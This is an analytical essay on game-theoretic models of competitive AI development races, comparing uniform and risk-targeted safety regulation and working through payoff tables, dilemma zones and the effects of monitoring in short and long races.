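# Uniform and Targeted Safety Rules in Competitive Technology Races

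## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

In a technology race, firms, laboratories or states compete to be first with a new product because the first to finish gets most of the reward. Competitors can often move faster by skipping safety work such as tests, reviews and ethical approvals. To prevent this, a government can require the same precautions in every race, or only in races where skipping them does more harm than good. Researchers study this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models such a race for artificial intelligence (AI), starting from the difficulty of knowing which technology needs regulation, and when.

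A small example with invented numbers shows why the answer might depend on risk. Two firms compete for a prize of €120 million. A firm needs twelve months to finish with full precautions and eight without them. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and firms that tie split it. A firm that skips the precautions risks a setback, such as a product failing in public, that wipes out its winnings. The prize does not then pass to the slower rival. Two such races differ only in this risk, which is 10% in one and 60% in the other.

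If both firms take precautions, each collects €60 million after twelve months, or €5 million a month. If both skip them, each collects its half after eight months, or €7.5 million a month before any setback. Allowing for the risk, that comes to €6.75 million a month in the low-risk race and €3 million in the high-risk one. With no rule in place the firms skip the precautions in both races, since a careless firm beats a careful one to the prize and the risk is not yet high enough to put it off. A law that forced precautions on everyone would therefore raise each firm's average earnings from 3 to 5 in the high-risk race, and cut them from 6.75 to 5 in the low-risk race. (The sum counts only what the firms earn per month, much as the 2020 paper does, and leaves out customers and bystanders.)

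Real races vary at least this much. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article by three of the model's authors, puts the number of AI races in the hundreds, some over digital marketing and others over military hardware. A marketing tool and a weapon do very different amounts of damage when they fail, which is the intuitive case against one rule for all races.

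### Why private and social interests part

Much of the trouble comes from the prize. A month's lead can decide which firm wins, so it is worth a great deal to that firm. It is worth far less to the competitors as a group, because nobody's odds improve if they all speed up by a month. Precautions take time as well as money, so every test a firm runs also lowers its chance of winning.

A firm may also ignore part of the harm it risks. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this the hazard externality. An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than whoever causes it. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any AI laboratory destroys what every laboratory stood to gain. With three equal laboratories, one that speeds up counts only about a third of the danger it adds, but all of its improved chance at the prize. It does not count losses to the public at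 all. One laboratory that slows down voluntarily does little to reduce the risk, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. A rule that binds all of them reduces the risk much more.

Han and colleagues leave the hazard externality out of their basic model, so a setback affects only the firm that took the risk. This is a strong assumption for AI, but a useful one, because if private and social interests still conflict when each firm suffers only from its own accidents, competition alone is enough to produce the conflict.

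### Uniform and targeted rules

A uniform rule is a safety requirement or penalty that applies equally to every race, whatever its risk. A targeted rule applies only to races, firms or products that meet some condition. A speed limit that applies only to one dangerous race is therefore targeted, even though it binds all the competitors in that race equally.

Environmental economists study the same choice in regulating air pollution. A tonne of a pollutant often does more damage in one place than in another, but the US emissions trading programmes examined in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources* (Fowlie and Muller, 2019) do not reflect this difference. The paper concludes that, with perfect information, penalties that vary with the damage always improve welfare. No regulator has perfect information, so the case for a uniform rule has to rest largely on what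 regulators cannot find out, or can find out only at great cost.

Lawmakers who want to target a rule can base it on the level of risk. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way. According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the European Commission proposed it as a risk-based framework organised around a system's intended purpose.

A rule can also target a kind of firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for the most powerful AI systems should cover large developers, using a trigger such as yearly spending on research and development rather than one based on the AI model itself. California's Senate Bill 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, used a model-based trigger. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as a rough stand-in for danger.

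A rule can also target a stage of production. One company typically builds a general-purpose AI model, and others adapt it for particular jobs, such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study the effects of a minimum safety standard that binds the general-purpose developer, the specialist who adapts the model, or both.

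Rules that target risk, firm size or place in the supply chain may cover different projects. A rule for firms above a spending threshold covers a large company's harmless project but misses a small company's dangerous one. It is in effect a uniform rule among the firms above the threshold. The race model applies most directly to rules that target risk. Its lessons for the other kinds depend on how well a firm's size or place in the supply chain predicts the risk of what it is building.

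### The parts of the 2020 model

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the preprint of the 2020 paper, describes a race as a series of development rounds. In each round, a firm either follows the safety precautions (SAFE) or skips them (UNSAFE). A firm that is always SAFE needs W rounds to finish (in the published version, W is an average). An UNSAFE firm develops faster by a factor of s, the speed advantage, and needs only W/s rounds.

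In each round, the competing firms divide an income, b. The first firm to finish the race wins a prize, B, which is much larger than b, and firms that finish together share it. A SAFE firm pays a safety cost, c, in every round.

The usual values are b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Two SAFE firms then split the income evenly and each pay the cost, which leaves each with 1 per round. If only one firm is SAFE, the income divides in proportion to speed, so the UNSAFE firm gets 2.4 and the SAFE firm gets 1.6, or 0.6 after its cost. Two UNSAFE firms get 2 each. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used exactly these payoffs with human players.

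A firm that is UNSAFE faces two risks. The setback risk, p, is the probability that a firm which is always UNSAFE loses everything it has gained. The risk is proportional to how often a firm is UNSAFE, so one that skips precautions in half the rounds faces half the risk. The detection probability, d, is the chance in each round that an UNSAFE firm is caught and earns nothing for that round. Han and colleagues treat detection as a simple form of regulation.

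The length of the race determines whether the prize or the income earned each round matters more to firms. In a short race, the prize divided by the number of rounds needed to win it far exceeds the income per round. For example, a prize of 10,000 in a race of 100 rounds is worth 100 a round, compared with an income of 4. In a long race, the income matters more. Over a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round.

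Firms follow one of three strategies: always SAFE, always UNSAFE, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe firm starts SAFE and then copies what its rival did in the previous round, so it switches to UNSAFE one round after its rival does. Game theorists call this rule tit-for-tat, and it has often sustained cooperation in repeated games.

The 2020 model describes an AI race, but its terms are general enough to cover races for patents, drugs and vaccines. Its application to policy is limited because its two options, SAFE and UNSAFE, tie caution to speed, so any rule that makes firms careful also slows them down. Gan's model separates the two. This matters for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model it does not slow the race,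 because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

### Dilemmas, coordination and imitation

The two races from the opening, and a third with a 70% risk, are enough to show the games involved. They correspond to short races. The sums leave out the income per round and the safety cost, which would hardly change them. The table gives a firm's average monthly earnings in millions of euros.

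| Own choice | Rival's choice | 10% risk | 60% risk | 70% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | 13.50 | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | 6.75 | 3.00 | 2.25 |

At a risk of 60%, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more by being UNSAFE whatever its rival does. It earns 6 instead of 5 against a SAFE rival, and 3 instead of 0 against an UNSAFE one. Both firms therefore choose UNSAFE and earn 3 each, although they would earn 5 each if both were SAFE. At a risk of 10%, a firm gains even more by choosing UNSAFE, but there is no dilemma because two UNSAFE firms earn more than two SAFE ones.

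Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a single round of their game only partly resembles a prisoner's dilemma. UNSAFE beats SAFE against either choice by the rival, as defection does in a prisoner's dilemma, but two UNSAFE firms get 2 each and two SAFE firms get only 1 each. Firms therefore lose nothing within the round when both are careless, and any damage comes through the setback.

At 70%, SAFE is now the better choice if the rival is SAFE (a payoff of 5 rather than 4.5), while UNSAFE is still better if the rival is UNSAFE. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, both firms SAFE or both UNSAFE. An outcome is stable if neither firm gains by switching alone. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same divide in a different model, where a disaster permanently ends every firm's profits. When the risk is low relative to the profit from advancing, a firm keeps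 going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. The paper quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their answers are consistent with a coordination game, but also with a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm would also welcome a pause that bound everybody.

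Knowing that two outcomes are stable does not tell anyone which of them to expect. Han and colleagues answer with evolutionary game theory, which replaces perfectly calculating players with a population whose members copy what works. Firms meet in races, compare their earnings and sometimes switch to the strategy of a firm that did better. In the usual formula, a firm using strategy Y adopts strategy X with probability

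1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_X − f_Y))),

where f_X and f_Y are the average earnings of the two strategies and β is the strength of imitation. If β is zero, earnings have no influence and the choice is a coin toss. The larger β is, the more reliably firms copy the better earner. Now and then a firm also tries a strategy at random, so the population never freezes entirely, and the authors calculate how often each strategy appears in the long run.

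Suppose half the firms in the 70% race are SAFE and half are UNSAFE, and they meet at random. A SAFE firm earns 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5. An UNSAFE firm averages 3.375. With β = 2, a SAFE firm that compares itself with an UNSAFE one has about an 85% chance of copying it. As UNSAFE spreads, the remaining SAFE firms meet other SAFE firms less often and earn even less. The population drifts towards all firms being UNSAFE and earning 2.25 each, instead of the 5 each would earn if all were SAFE.

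In this race, UNSAFE is the risk-dominant strategy, meaning that it does better on average than SAFE against an even mix of the two. It therefore tends to spread by imitation, and SAFE can persist only if more than about 82% of firms are already SAFE. If the setback risk rises to 80%, SAFE becomes risk-dominant, averaging 2.5 against the even mix while UNSAFE averages 2.25. SAFE then needs only about 43% of firms to start spreading.

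## Short races: where a safety rule helps and where it costs

The prize dominates a short race, so all that matters to a firm is whether it wins, how soon, and whether a setback then wipes out its winnings. Han and colleagues use this to derive two thresholds for the risk of a setback. Above 1 − 1/s, firms earn more on average if all of them are SAFE. But firms that copy whoever earns more become SAFE only above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s). Between the two thresholds, firms stay UNSAFE and earn less as a result, so a safety rule can make them better off.

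### What each firm earns per round

A firm's payoff per round has two parts, its income and its share of the prize. The income depends on speed and on the detection probability, d:

- Two SAFE firms each earn b/2 − c.
- A SAFE firm with an UNSAFE rival earns (1 − d)·b/(s + 1) + d·b − c, because it takes the whole income in any round when its rival's conduct comes to light.
- An UNSAFE firm with a SAFE rival earns (1 − d)·s·b/(s + 1).
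- Two UNSAFE firms each earn (1 − d²)·b/2. A firm loses its share when its own conduct comes to light, but takes the rival's share when only the rival's does.

Two SAFE firms split the prize after W rounds, so each gets B/(2W) a round. Two UNSAFE firms split it after W/s rounds, so each gets sB/(2W) a round. An UNSAFE firm racing a SAFE one takes the whole prize, or sB/W a round. An UNSAFE firm keeps its earnings with probability 1 − p, so its average payoff is 1 − p times the sum of its prize and income.

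The paper's main example has a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds, b = 4, c = 1, d = 0.5 and s = 1.5. These values give the following payoffs per round, first before any setback and then at three levels of risk.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Before setbacks | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
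| UNSAFE | SAFE | 151.2 | 121.0 | 60.5 | 15.1 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | 76.5 | 61.2 | 30.6 | 7.7 |

Almost all of this money comes from the prize. Even with a 50% chance of detection in every round, an UNSAFE firm facing a SAFE one loses only 1.2 a round in income, out of more than 150. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which a firm that is found out keeps losing income for several more rounds. This changed nothing in short races, because the firm still wins the prize. A regulator that can only keep an unsafe firm's current product off the market therefore has very little influence on a short race.

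### The two boundaries

Social welfare in this model is the average payoff of the racing firms per round. To find when SAFE conduct gives more of it, drop the small income terms and compare the prize money in the two cases. All-SAFE is better when

B/(2W) > (1 − p)·sB/(2W).

B and W cancel, which leaves 1 > (1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/s. The product (1 − p)s is the gain from speed after allowing for setbacks. Two UNSAFE firms share the same prize as two SAFE ones, but they reach it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. At s = 1.5, the boundary is p = 0.33. Including the income again doesn't change the boundary in this example, because 51 is exactly two thirds of 76.5.

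At low risk, the benefit of being UNSAFE thus comes mostly from finishing early. Players don't get this benefit in the game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran with humans, because the race lasts nine rounds on average however fast they go. Speed decides who wins but does not make the prize come sooner. Two SAFE players average 59 over the whole game and two UNSAFE players average 68 before setbacks, so two SAFE players do better than two UNSAFE players once the risk passes only 0.13.

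Whether firms will actually be SAFE is a separate matter. SAFE tends to spread when it is risk-dominant, and the test for that is an even mix of rivals, so take one race against each kind. A SAFE firm gets half a prize from the SAFE rival and nothing from the UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE firm gets a whole prize from the SAFE rival and half a prize from the UNSAFE one, so it collects one and a half prizes where the SAFE firm collects half of one. That is three times as much, and it also arrives s times sooner. SAFE therefore does better only when 1 > 3(1 − p)s, or

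p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5 this is 0.78, or 0.77 with the income included. The two boundaries differ because the factor of 3 comes entirely from taking prizes from other firms, so it raises what a single firm can gain by being UNSAFE but not the firms' combined earnings.

Han and colleagues call the range below 1 − 1/s the innovation zone, where firms play UNSAFE and earn more than they would by playing SAFE. The compliance zone is the range above 1 − 1/(3s), where firms play SAFE and earn more than they would by playing UNSAFE. The range in between is the dilemma zone.

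In a short race, the boundary of the dilemma zone is the same for both kinds of safe firm. Conditionally safe firms punish an UNSAFE rival by becoming UNSAFE themselves, but this does not narrow the zone because they react one round late. By then the rival has a lead that they never make up, so they win no prize and average about 1.5 a round. The paper's formula leaves out the setback risk they run after switching, but this hardly matters because so little is at stake.

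Both boundaries rise with the speed advantage, though not at the same rate:

| Speed advantage (s) | All-SAFE gives more welfare above | SAFE spreads above | Width of the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

The dilemma zone is widest when skipping precautions saves very little time. A firm that is 10% faster than its rival still takes the entire prize, but if both are 10% faster, each gets its half only 10% sooner. Small shortcuts are therefore the most likely to benefit a single firm but harm the group. When the speed advantage is large, all-UNSAFE gives the higher welfare even at quite high risks.

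### The same race at three levels of risk

In the example, changing only the risk, p, can produce three different games. At a risk of 0.2, a firm earns more by being UNSAFE whatever its rival does, and two UNSAFE firms earn more than two SAFE ones, 61.2 against 51. Game theorists call this ordering a deadlock, as Fernández Domingos and Han do for a single round of their game. The firms have no problem for a safety rule to solve, and forcing them to be SAFE would lower each firm's earnings by 10.2 a round, or a sixth.

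At 0.6, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier race with a 60% risk. Both firms choose UNSAFE and earn 30.6 each, and the same rule would raise their earnings by two thirds.

At a 90% risk, the race is a stag hunt, a coordination game like the earlier race with a 70% risk. It is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or, if they do not trust one another, settle for a hare each. Against a SAFE rival, a firm now earns 51 by being SAFE and 15.1 by being UNSAFE. Against an UNSAFE rival, it earns 1.8 by being SAFE and 7.7 by being UNSAFE.

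People who write about AI races often decide in advance which of these games a race is. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety problems as games, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. In the race model, the same race can be either game, depending on the level of risk. The difference matters for policy because in a prisoner's dilemma a firm needs a reason to be SAFE even when its rival is SAFE, while in a stag hunt it may only need to be confident that its rival will be SAFE.

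### Do firms settle where the boundaries predict?

Han and colleagues checked the boundaries by calculating the long-run behaviour of a population of 100 firms. They assumed that firms try strategies at random so rarely that a new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The population therefore spends nearly all its time with every firm following the same strategy, and the calculation gives the share of time spent on each strategy.

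In the main example, with an imitation strength (β) of 0.1, always UNSAFE dominates at a risk of 0.6, while the two safe strategies dominate at 0.9. The three zones also appeared each time the analysis was repeated over a range of speeds and risks, with β at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and again without conditionally safe firms.

Weak imitation does blur the boundaries between zones. A risk of 0.9 is in the middle of what should be the compliance zone. Yet by the paper's formulas, a population with only the always SAFE and always UNSAFE strategies spends about 19% of its time at that risk in the all-UNSAFE state when β = 0.001, and practically none when β = 0.01.

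Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, tested the same boundaries by simulating individual firms rather than calculating long-run shares. They used stronger imitation (β = 1), risks from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and speed advantages from 1 to 5. Where every firm could meet every other, the results again matched the three zones. But each simulated firm started with a random strategy, so about half were SAFE from the outset, and the factor of 3 comes from the same even mix. The agreement is therefore good evidence about a new industry with no settled habits, but much weaker evidence about one in which every firm already skips the precautions.

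### Where a rule may help firms coordinate

The starting point matters because the three zones hide a further threshold. A firm that switches to UNSAFE while its rival stays SAFE wins a whole prize instead of half, and s times sooner, so all-SAFE is stable only when 1 > 2(1 − p)s, or

p > 1 − 1/(2s).

At s = 1.5 this is 0.67, which is inside the dilemma zone. All-UNSAFE remains stable at almost any risk, because a lone SAFE firm never beats an UNSAFE rival to the prize. In the example, it is stable until the risk reaches about 0.98. The race therefore has two stable outcomes when the risk is between 0.67 and about 0.98, a range that covers the top of the dilemma zone and nearly all of the compliance zone.

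Fernández Domingos and Han find the same pattern with their own payoffs. When each player must be either always SAFE or always UNSAFE, the only equilibrium, or stable outcome, is all-UNSAFE if the risk is below 0.515 and all-SAFE if it is above 0.921. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria.

The outcome depends on how many firms are SAFE at the start. In the 2020 example, at a risk of 0.7, SAFE starts to spread only if about 79% of firms are already SAFE. At a risk of 0.9, the threshold is about 14%.

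How long a safety rule needs to last depends on whether the risk is above or below 0.67. At a risk of 0.6 it has to be permanent, because every firm would go back to being UNSAFE as soon as the government repealed it. At 0.7 a temporary rule could have a lasting effect, since firms might stay SAFE after a repeal as long as no more than about a fifth of them lapsed. The dilemma remains at 0.7, because UNSAFE still does better against an even mix of SAFE and UNSAFE firms.

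This conflicts with the paper in the compliance zone, where Han and colleagues state that regulating unsafe behaviour will have no effect because firms choose to be SAFE anyway. That is right for the long-run averages, since at a risk of 0.9 the population ends up all-SAFE and practically never leaves that state. But it may take a very long time to get there. Suppose that 99 firms are UNSAFE and one tries being SAFE. With β = 0.1, the paper's formula gives that firm about a one in a thousand chance of eventually converting the rest, compared with one in a hundred if firms imitated each other regardless of earnings. With β = 1, the strength in Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulations, the chance is less than one in a billion billion. An industry that started out UNSAFE would stay that way for any period relevant to a government, with each firm earning 7.7 a round instead of 51.

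A rule could move such an industry toward safety quickly without covering every firm. If it made 20 of the 100 firms SAFE, the others would start to earn more by copying them. A rule could also stop the industry from moving away from safety, for example after a few prominent firms abandon their precautions and win.

Han and colleagues concede that encouraging safe conduct in the compliance zone may help while firms are still experimenting, because they are not yet copying the best earners. A bad starting point is the biggest problem when imitation is strong, so a rule may be useful in the compliance zone whether imitation is weak or strong.

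All-SAFE may also be less stable than the formula suggests. The 2020 model doesn't let a firm cheat briefly. Fernández Domingos and Han add a strategy in which a firm starts UNSAFE and then copies its rival's last move. Against a rival that is always SAFE, the firm skips the precautions once, gains half a step and wins the whole prize at almost no risk. With this strategy available, always SAFE is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they study (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9). At 0.9, the only equilibrium is for both players to be conditionally safe.

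The same tactic would work in the 2020 race if half a step is enough to win. A firm that played UNSAFE in one round out of a hundred would take on a hundredth of the setback risk and win the whole prize instead of half. Even at very high risk, fear of a setback would then not be enough to keep firms SAFE. It would also take rivals who respond by playing UNSAFE themselves, or a regulator able to spot a brief lapse.

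### What one rule for every short race would gain and lose

Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs a safety rule only if it falls in the dilemma zone. They warn that a misplaced rule does the most damage in the innovation zone, where welfare is highest of all when risk is low and the speed advantage is large. Han, Santos and colleagues report in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that penalties on every risk-taking firm similarly stifled useful innovation wherever the gain from speed outweighed the risk.

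Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) advise in The Conversation that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate. The formulas support this advice when the risk is moderate, but not for short races in general, because the races in which a safety rule destroys the most value are also short.

The gains and losses depend heavily on s. Suppose that a government must either require SAFE conduct in every short race or have no rule at all, that setback risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that firms behave as the two boundaries predict. As in the example, the prize is worth 50 a round to a SAFE firm. At s = 1.5, averaged over all races, the rule costs 4.2 a round in the innovation zone and gains 7.4 in the dilemma zone, so it is better than having no rule. At s = 2 it costs 12.5 and gains 5.6, so the government should not impose it. The two effects balance at s = 5/3.

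A rule that applied only to races with a risk above 1 − 1/s would keep all of the uniform rule's gain and avoid its loss at any speed advantage s. The speed advantage at which the uniform rule's loss begins to outweigh its gain depends on the assumption that risks are evenly spread. It is smaller if more races are low-risk and larger if more fall in the dilemma zone.

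## Long races: when firms are more cautious than is good for them

In a long race the prize is too distant to affect firms' choices, and they depend on the income they earn each round. They divide the same total income however fast they work, so as a group they gain from skipping precautions only if the precautions cost more than the setbacks they prevent. Han and colleagues find that the problem of the short race then reverses: at moderate risks firms stay SAFE although they would earn more if all of them were UNSAFE. The researchers conclude that a government may need to promote risk-taking. Their argument for leaving long races alone is stronger than their argument for pushing firms towards risk.

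### Where all-SAFE pays more

The long-race example keeps the prize of 10,000 and the usual b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, but stretches the race to a million rounds, so the sums below ignore the prize. Two SAFE firms earn b/2 − c each, or 1. Two UNSAFE firms earn (1 − p)(1 − d²)·b/2 each, after allowing for setbacks and detection. All-SAFE gives more welfare when

b/2 − c > (1 − p)(1 − d²)·b/2,

which rearranges to

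p > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − d²)).

The boundary no longer depends on the speed advantage. With no detection, it is 2c/b, the safety cost as a share of a firm's income. Precautions cost 1 out of an income of 2, so skipping them benefits the group as long as the risk of losing everything is below 0.50.

### Where firms stay SAFE

As before, the strategy that earns more against an even mix of SAFE and UNSAFE rivals tends to spread. With no detection, an always SAFE firm earns 1 against a SAFE rival and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one, for a total of 1.6. An always UNSAFE firm earns 2.4 and 2 against the same rivals, for a total of 4.4 before setbacks. SAFE does better only when 1.6 > 4.4(1 − p), which requires a risk p above 0.64. Speed still matters because the faster firm takes a bigger share of each round's income, and at s = 4 the boundary would be 0.85.

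With only these two strategies, a long race without monitoring would have the same problem as a short one. Between 0.50 and 0.64, firms would play UNSAFE and earn less as a result.

Conditionally safe firms change the picture. In a short race they react a round too late and lose the prize, but in a long race one bad round among hundreds of thousands costs them practically nothing. Against a SAFE rival such a firm earns 1. Against an UNSAFE rival it earns 0.6 in the opening round and 2 in every round after that. Its total over the even mix is therefore 3. The always UNSAFE firm now earns 2 before setbacks from either kind of rival, because the conditionally safe one soon copies it. Conditional safety does better when 3 > 4(1 − p), or p > 0.25. With detection the boundary becomes

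p > 1/2 − (b − 2c)/(2b(1 − d²)),

which is always half the welfare boundary.

In the dilemma zone of a long race, between 0.25 and 0.50, conditionally safe firms keep the field SAFE although all-UNSAFE would give a higher payoff. The problem changes from too little caution to too much at a race length of about 9,000 rounds, where the two boundaries cross and the prize is worth roughly 1.1 a round.

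For one such race, with a setback risk of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.1, Han and colleagues calculated that a population of 100 firms spends 13% of its time with every firm always UNSAFE, 17% with every firm always SAFE and 70% with every firm conditionally safe. By the paper's formulas, average welfare is about 1.03 a round, compared with 1.19 if every firm were UNSAFE. The payoffs per round in this race, leaving out the prize, are as follows.

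| Own strategy | Against always SAFE | Against always UNSAFE | Against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Always UNSAFE | 1.30 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Conditionally safe | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

### How much of the caution comes from retaliation

Han and colleagues attribute this caution to the threat that rivals will turn UNSAFE too. An UNSAFE firm profits from a SAFE rival partly by taking some of its income. A conditionally safe rival ends that gain by switching to UNSAFE after one round, which cuts the UNSAFE firm's earnings from 1.30 to 1.19. People reacted this way in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, where a rival's UNSAFE choice in the previous round was the most robust predictor that a player would choose UNSAFE. However, that race was far too short to test the claim about long ones.

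But the threat is weak, because retaliation leaves both firms UNSAFE, and in this range of risk two UNSAFE firms earn more than two SAFE ones. The firm that provoked the retaliation ends up with 1.19 instead of the 1.00 it would have earned by staying SAFE.

The number that keeps conditional safety ahead is the 1.98 in the bottom row. It is that high because the payoff formula omits the setback risk that a conditionally safe firm runs once it copies an UNSAFE rival, contrary to the paper's own description of the risk. The omission hardly mattered in short races, but here it decides the result. With the risk included, the 1.98 falls to 1.19, and without detection the test becomes

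1 + 2(1 − p) > 4(1 − p),

or p > 0.50. That is exactly the welfare boundary. So retaliation by itself moves the boundary from 0.64 to 0.50, which brings the firms' conduct into line with their joint interest. The missing setback moves it the rest of the way to 0.25 and creates the excess caution. If the population calculation includes the setback, all-UNSAFE takes up nearly three quarters of the time at p = 0.4 instead of 13%.

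The formula would be justified if the model is read as letting only a winner suffer a setback. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe the setback risk as growing with the precautions that the winning team skipped, and in the human experiment only a winner or joint winner could suffer a setback. A conditionally safe firm finishes just behind its UNSAFE rival, so on this reading it faces no setback risk. That is plausible for a product that fails at launch. It is much less plausible for a race whose finish hardly matters, where two firms have sold equally careless products for hundreds of thousands of rounds and only the one half a step ahead can suffer a setback.

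Even with the paper's payoffs, the loss depends on how often firms try new strategies. A rare conditionally safe firm among UNSAFE firms earns 1.98, compared with their 1.19, but when nearly every firm is conditionally safe, an UNSAFE firm earns more than the others. So neither strategy permanently eliminates the other. A large population that kept trying both would stay near 80% conditionally safe and 20% always UNSAFE, and every firm would average 1.19, the same as if all were UNSAFE. The published results show a loss because the calculation assumes that firms very rarely try new strategies.

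### What monitoring does to welfare

Monitoring is a second source of excess caution, and it does not depend on the missing setback. The income that a SAFE firm gains when a regulator exposes its rival makes SAFE more attractive to a single firm without raising what the two firms earn together. In the short race, by contrast, the UNSAFE firm gained by taking the prize from others. Once the detection probability d passes about 0.18, even always SAFE firms persist at risks where firms would earn more if all were UNSAFE. At d = 0.3, always SAFE tends to spread above a risk of 0.34, while all-SAFE gives the higher welfare only above 0.45.

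Heavy monitoring also makes retaliation less useful, because the regulator can catch the retaliating firm as well. Even without a charge for setbacks, at d = 0.5 a firm that is always SAFE earns 1.8 per round against an UNSAFE rival, while a conditionally safe firm earns only 1.5.

Han and colleagues plot average welfare at four levels of risk as the chance of detection rises from zero to one. The last column of the table below adds the payoff if every firm played UNSAFE without monitoring.

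| Setback risk (p) | Welfare with no detection | Welfare with certain detection | All-UNSAFE with no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 1.6 | about 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.03 | 1.005 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.000 | 1.005 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | about 1.005 | about 1.005 | 0.2 |

Monitoring has a large effect only at the lowest risk, where it costs the firms more than a third of their earnings. At a risk of 0.4, inside the dilemma zone, the authors recommend less monitoring, but abolishing it raises welfare by only 0.025 a round, because conditionally safe firms keep the field SAFE with or without a regulator. A government that wanted the full 1.2 would have to change the firms' conduct another way, perhaps by subsidising faster development.

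At a risk of 0.9, the paper reports that an intermediate level of monitoring is best, and it repeats this in its discussion as a lesson for policy. But the results at that risk range only from 1.0047 to 1.0050, a difference of 0.03%, which is too small to guide a regulator's choice of monitoring level.

Part of the loss at low risk comes from how the model treats detection. When the regulator catches two UNSAFE firms in the same round, which happens with probability d², that round's income disappears. At a risk of 0.1 and d = 0.5, this alone lowers the two firms' earnings from 1.8 to 1.35. If the firms respond by becoming SAFE, their earnings drop to 1. More than half of the gap between 1.8 and 1 is therefore income that monitoring would destroy, and the rest comes from caution that leaves the firms worse off.

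A fine would work differently, since the money would go to the public instead of vanishing. The penalty in the model is more like a regulator keeping a product off the market. Above d = 0.71, monitoring lowers the welfare from all-UNSAFE so much that it never exceeds the welfare from all-SAFE, even at zero risk, so firms no longer forgo a better outcome by being SAFE. According to the paper, strong monitoring removes the dilemma zone in this way, though at lower welfare.

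Lasting penalties made no difference in short races, but they are powerful in long ones. Han and colleagues find that if a firm caught being UNSAFE loses its income for a large part of the remaining race, the effect is the same as if detection were certain, so even occasional inspections would push firms to be SAFE at every level of risk. Suspending a company's licence for years would therefore suit a dangerous long race, but would do the most damage in a low-risk one.

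### Should a government promote risk-taking?

The case for active encouragement depends on the excess caution between 0.25 and 0.50, which is mostly due to the missing setback. It also depends on precautions being expensive, as they are when the safety cost is 1, or half of a firm's income. If precautions cost a tenth of a firm's income (c = 0.2), the welfare boundary falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The range in which more risk would raise welfare in the model then shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10, and few regulators could measure risk precisely enough to know whether it falls in that range.

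Differences between firms further weaken the case for encouraging risk-taking. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated long races in which a few firms had many more competitors than the rest, and found that firms needed little encouragement to take risks. Their firms had no conditional strategy, so any excess caution came from monitoring. In the same simulations, some firms stayed UNSAFE even at risk levels where all-SAFE would have produced a higher payoff, and encouraging risk-taking would have made that worse.

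The sums at stake in long races look small beside those in short races. On the paper's maps, average welfare peaks near 1.55 a round in long races and near 250 in short ones. The long-race peak reflects weak imitation, but even with no risk and no detection, two UNSAFE firms would earn only about 2 each per round. Per-round figures exaggerate the difference, however, because 0.16 a round over hundreds of thousands of rounds adds up to more than the entire prize. The figures also exclude any harm to outsiders, which would count against encouraging risk in a race of any length.

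In The Conversation, three of the authors write more mildly that "AI marathons" need regulation "less urgently" than sprints, and that regulating them kept them from reaching their potential. This milder advice holds up better. Suppose again that setback risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a government requires SAFE conduct in every long race, with no other monitoring. Under the paper's boundaries, the requirement causes an average loss of 0.19 a round and no gain, because firms are never UNSAFE where it hurts them. If conditionally safe firms bear their own setbacks, the loss rises to 0.25. If no firm retaliates, the loss is still 0.25 and the gain is only 0.02.

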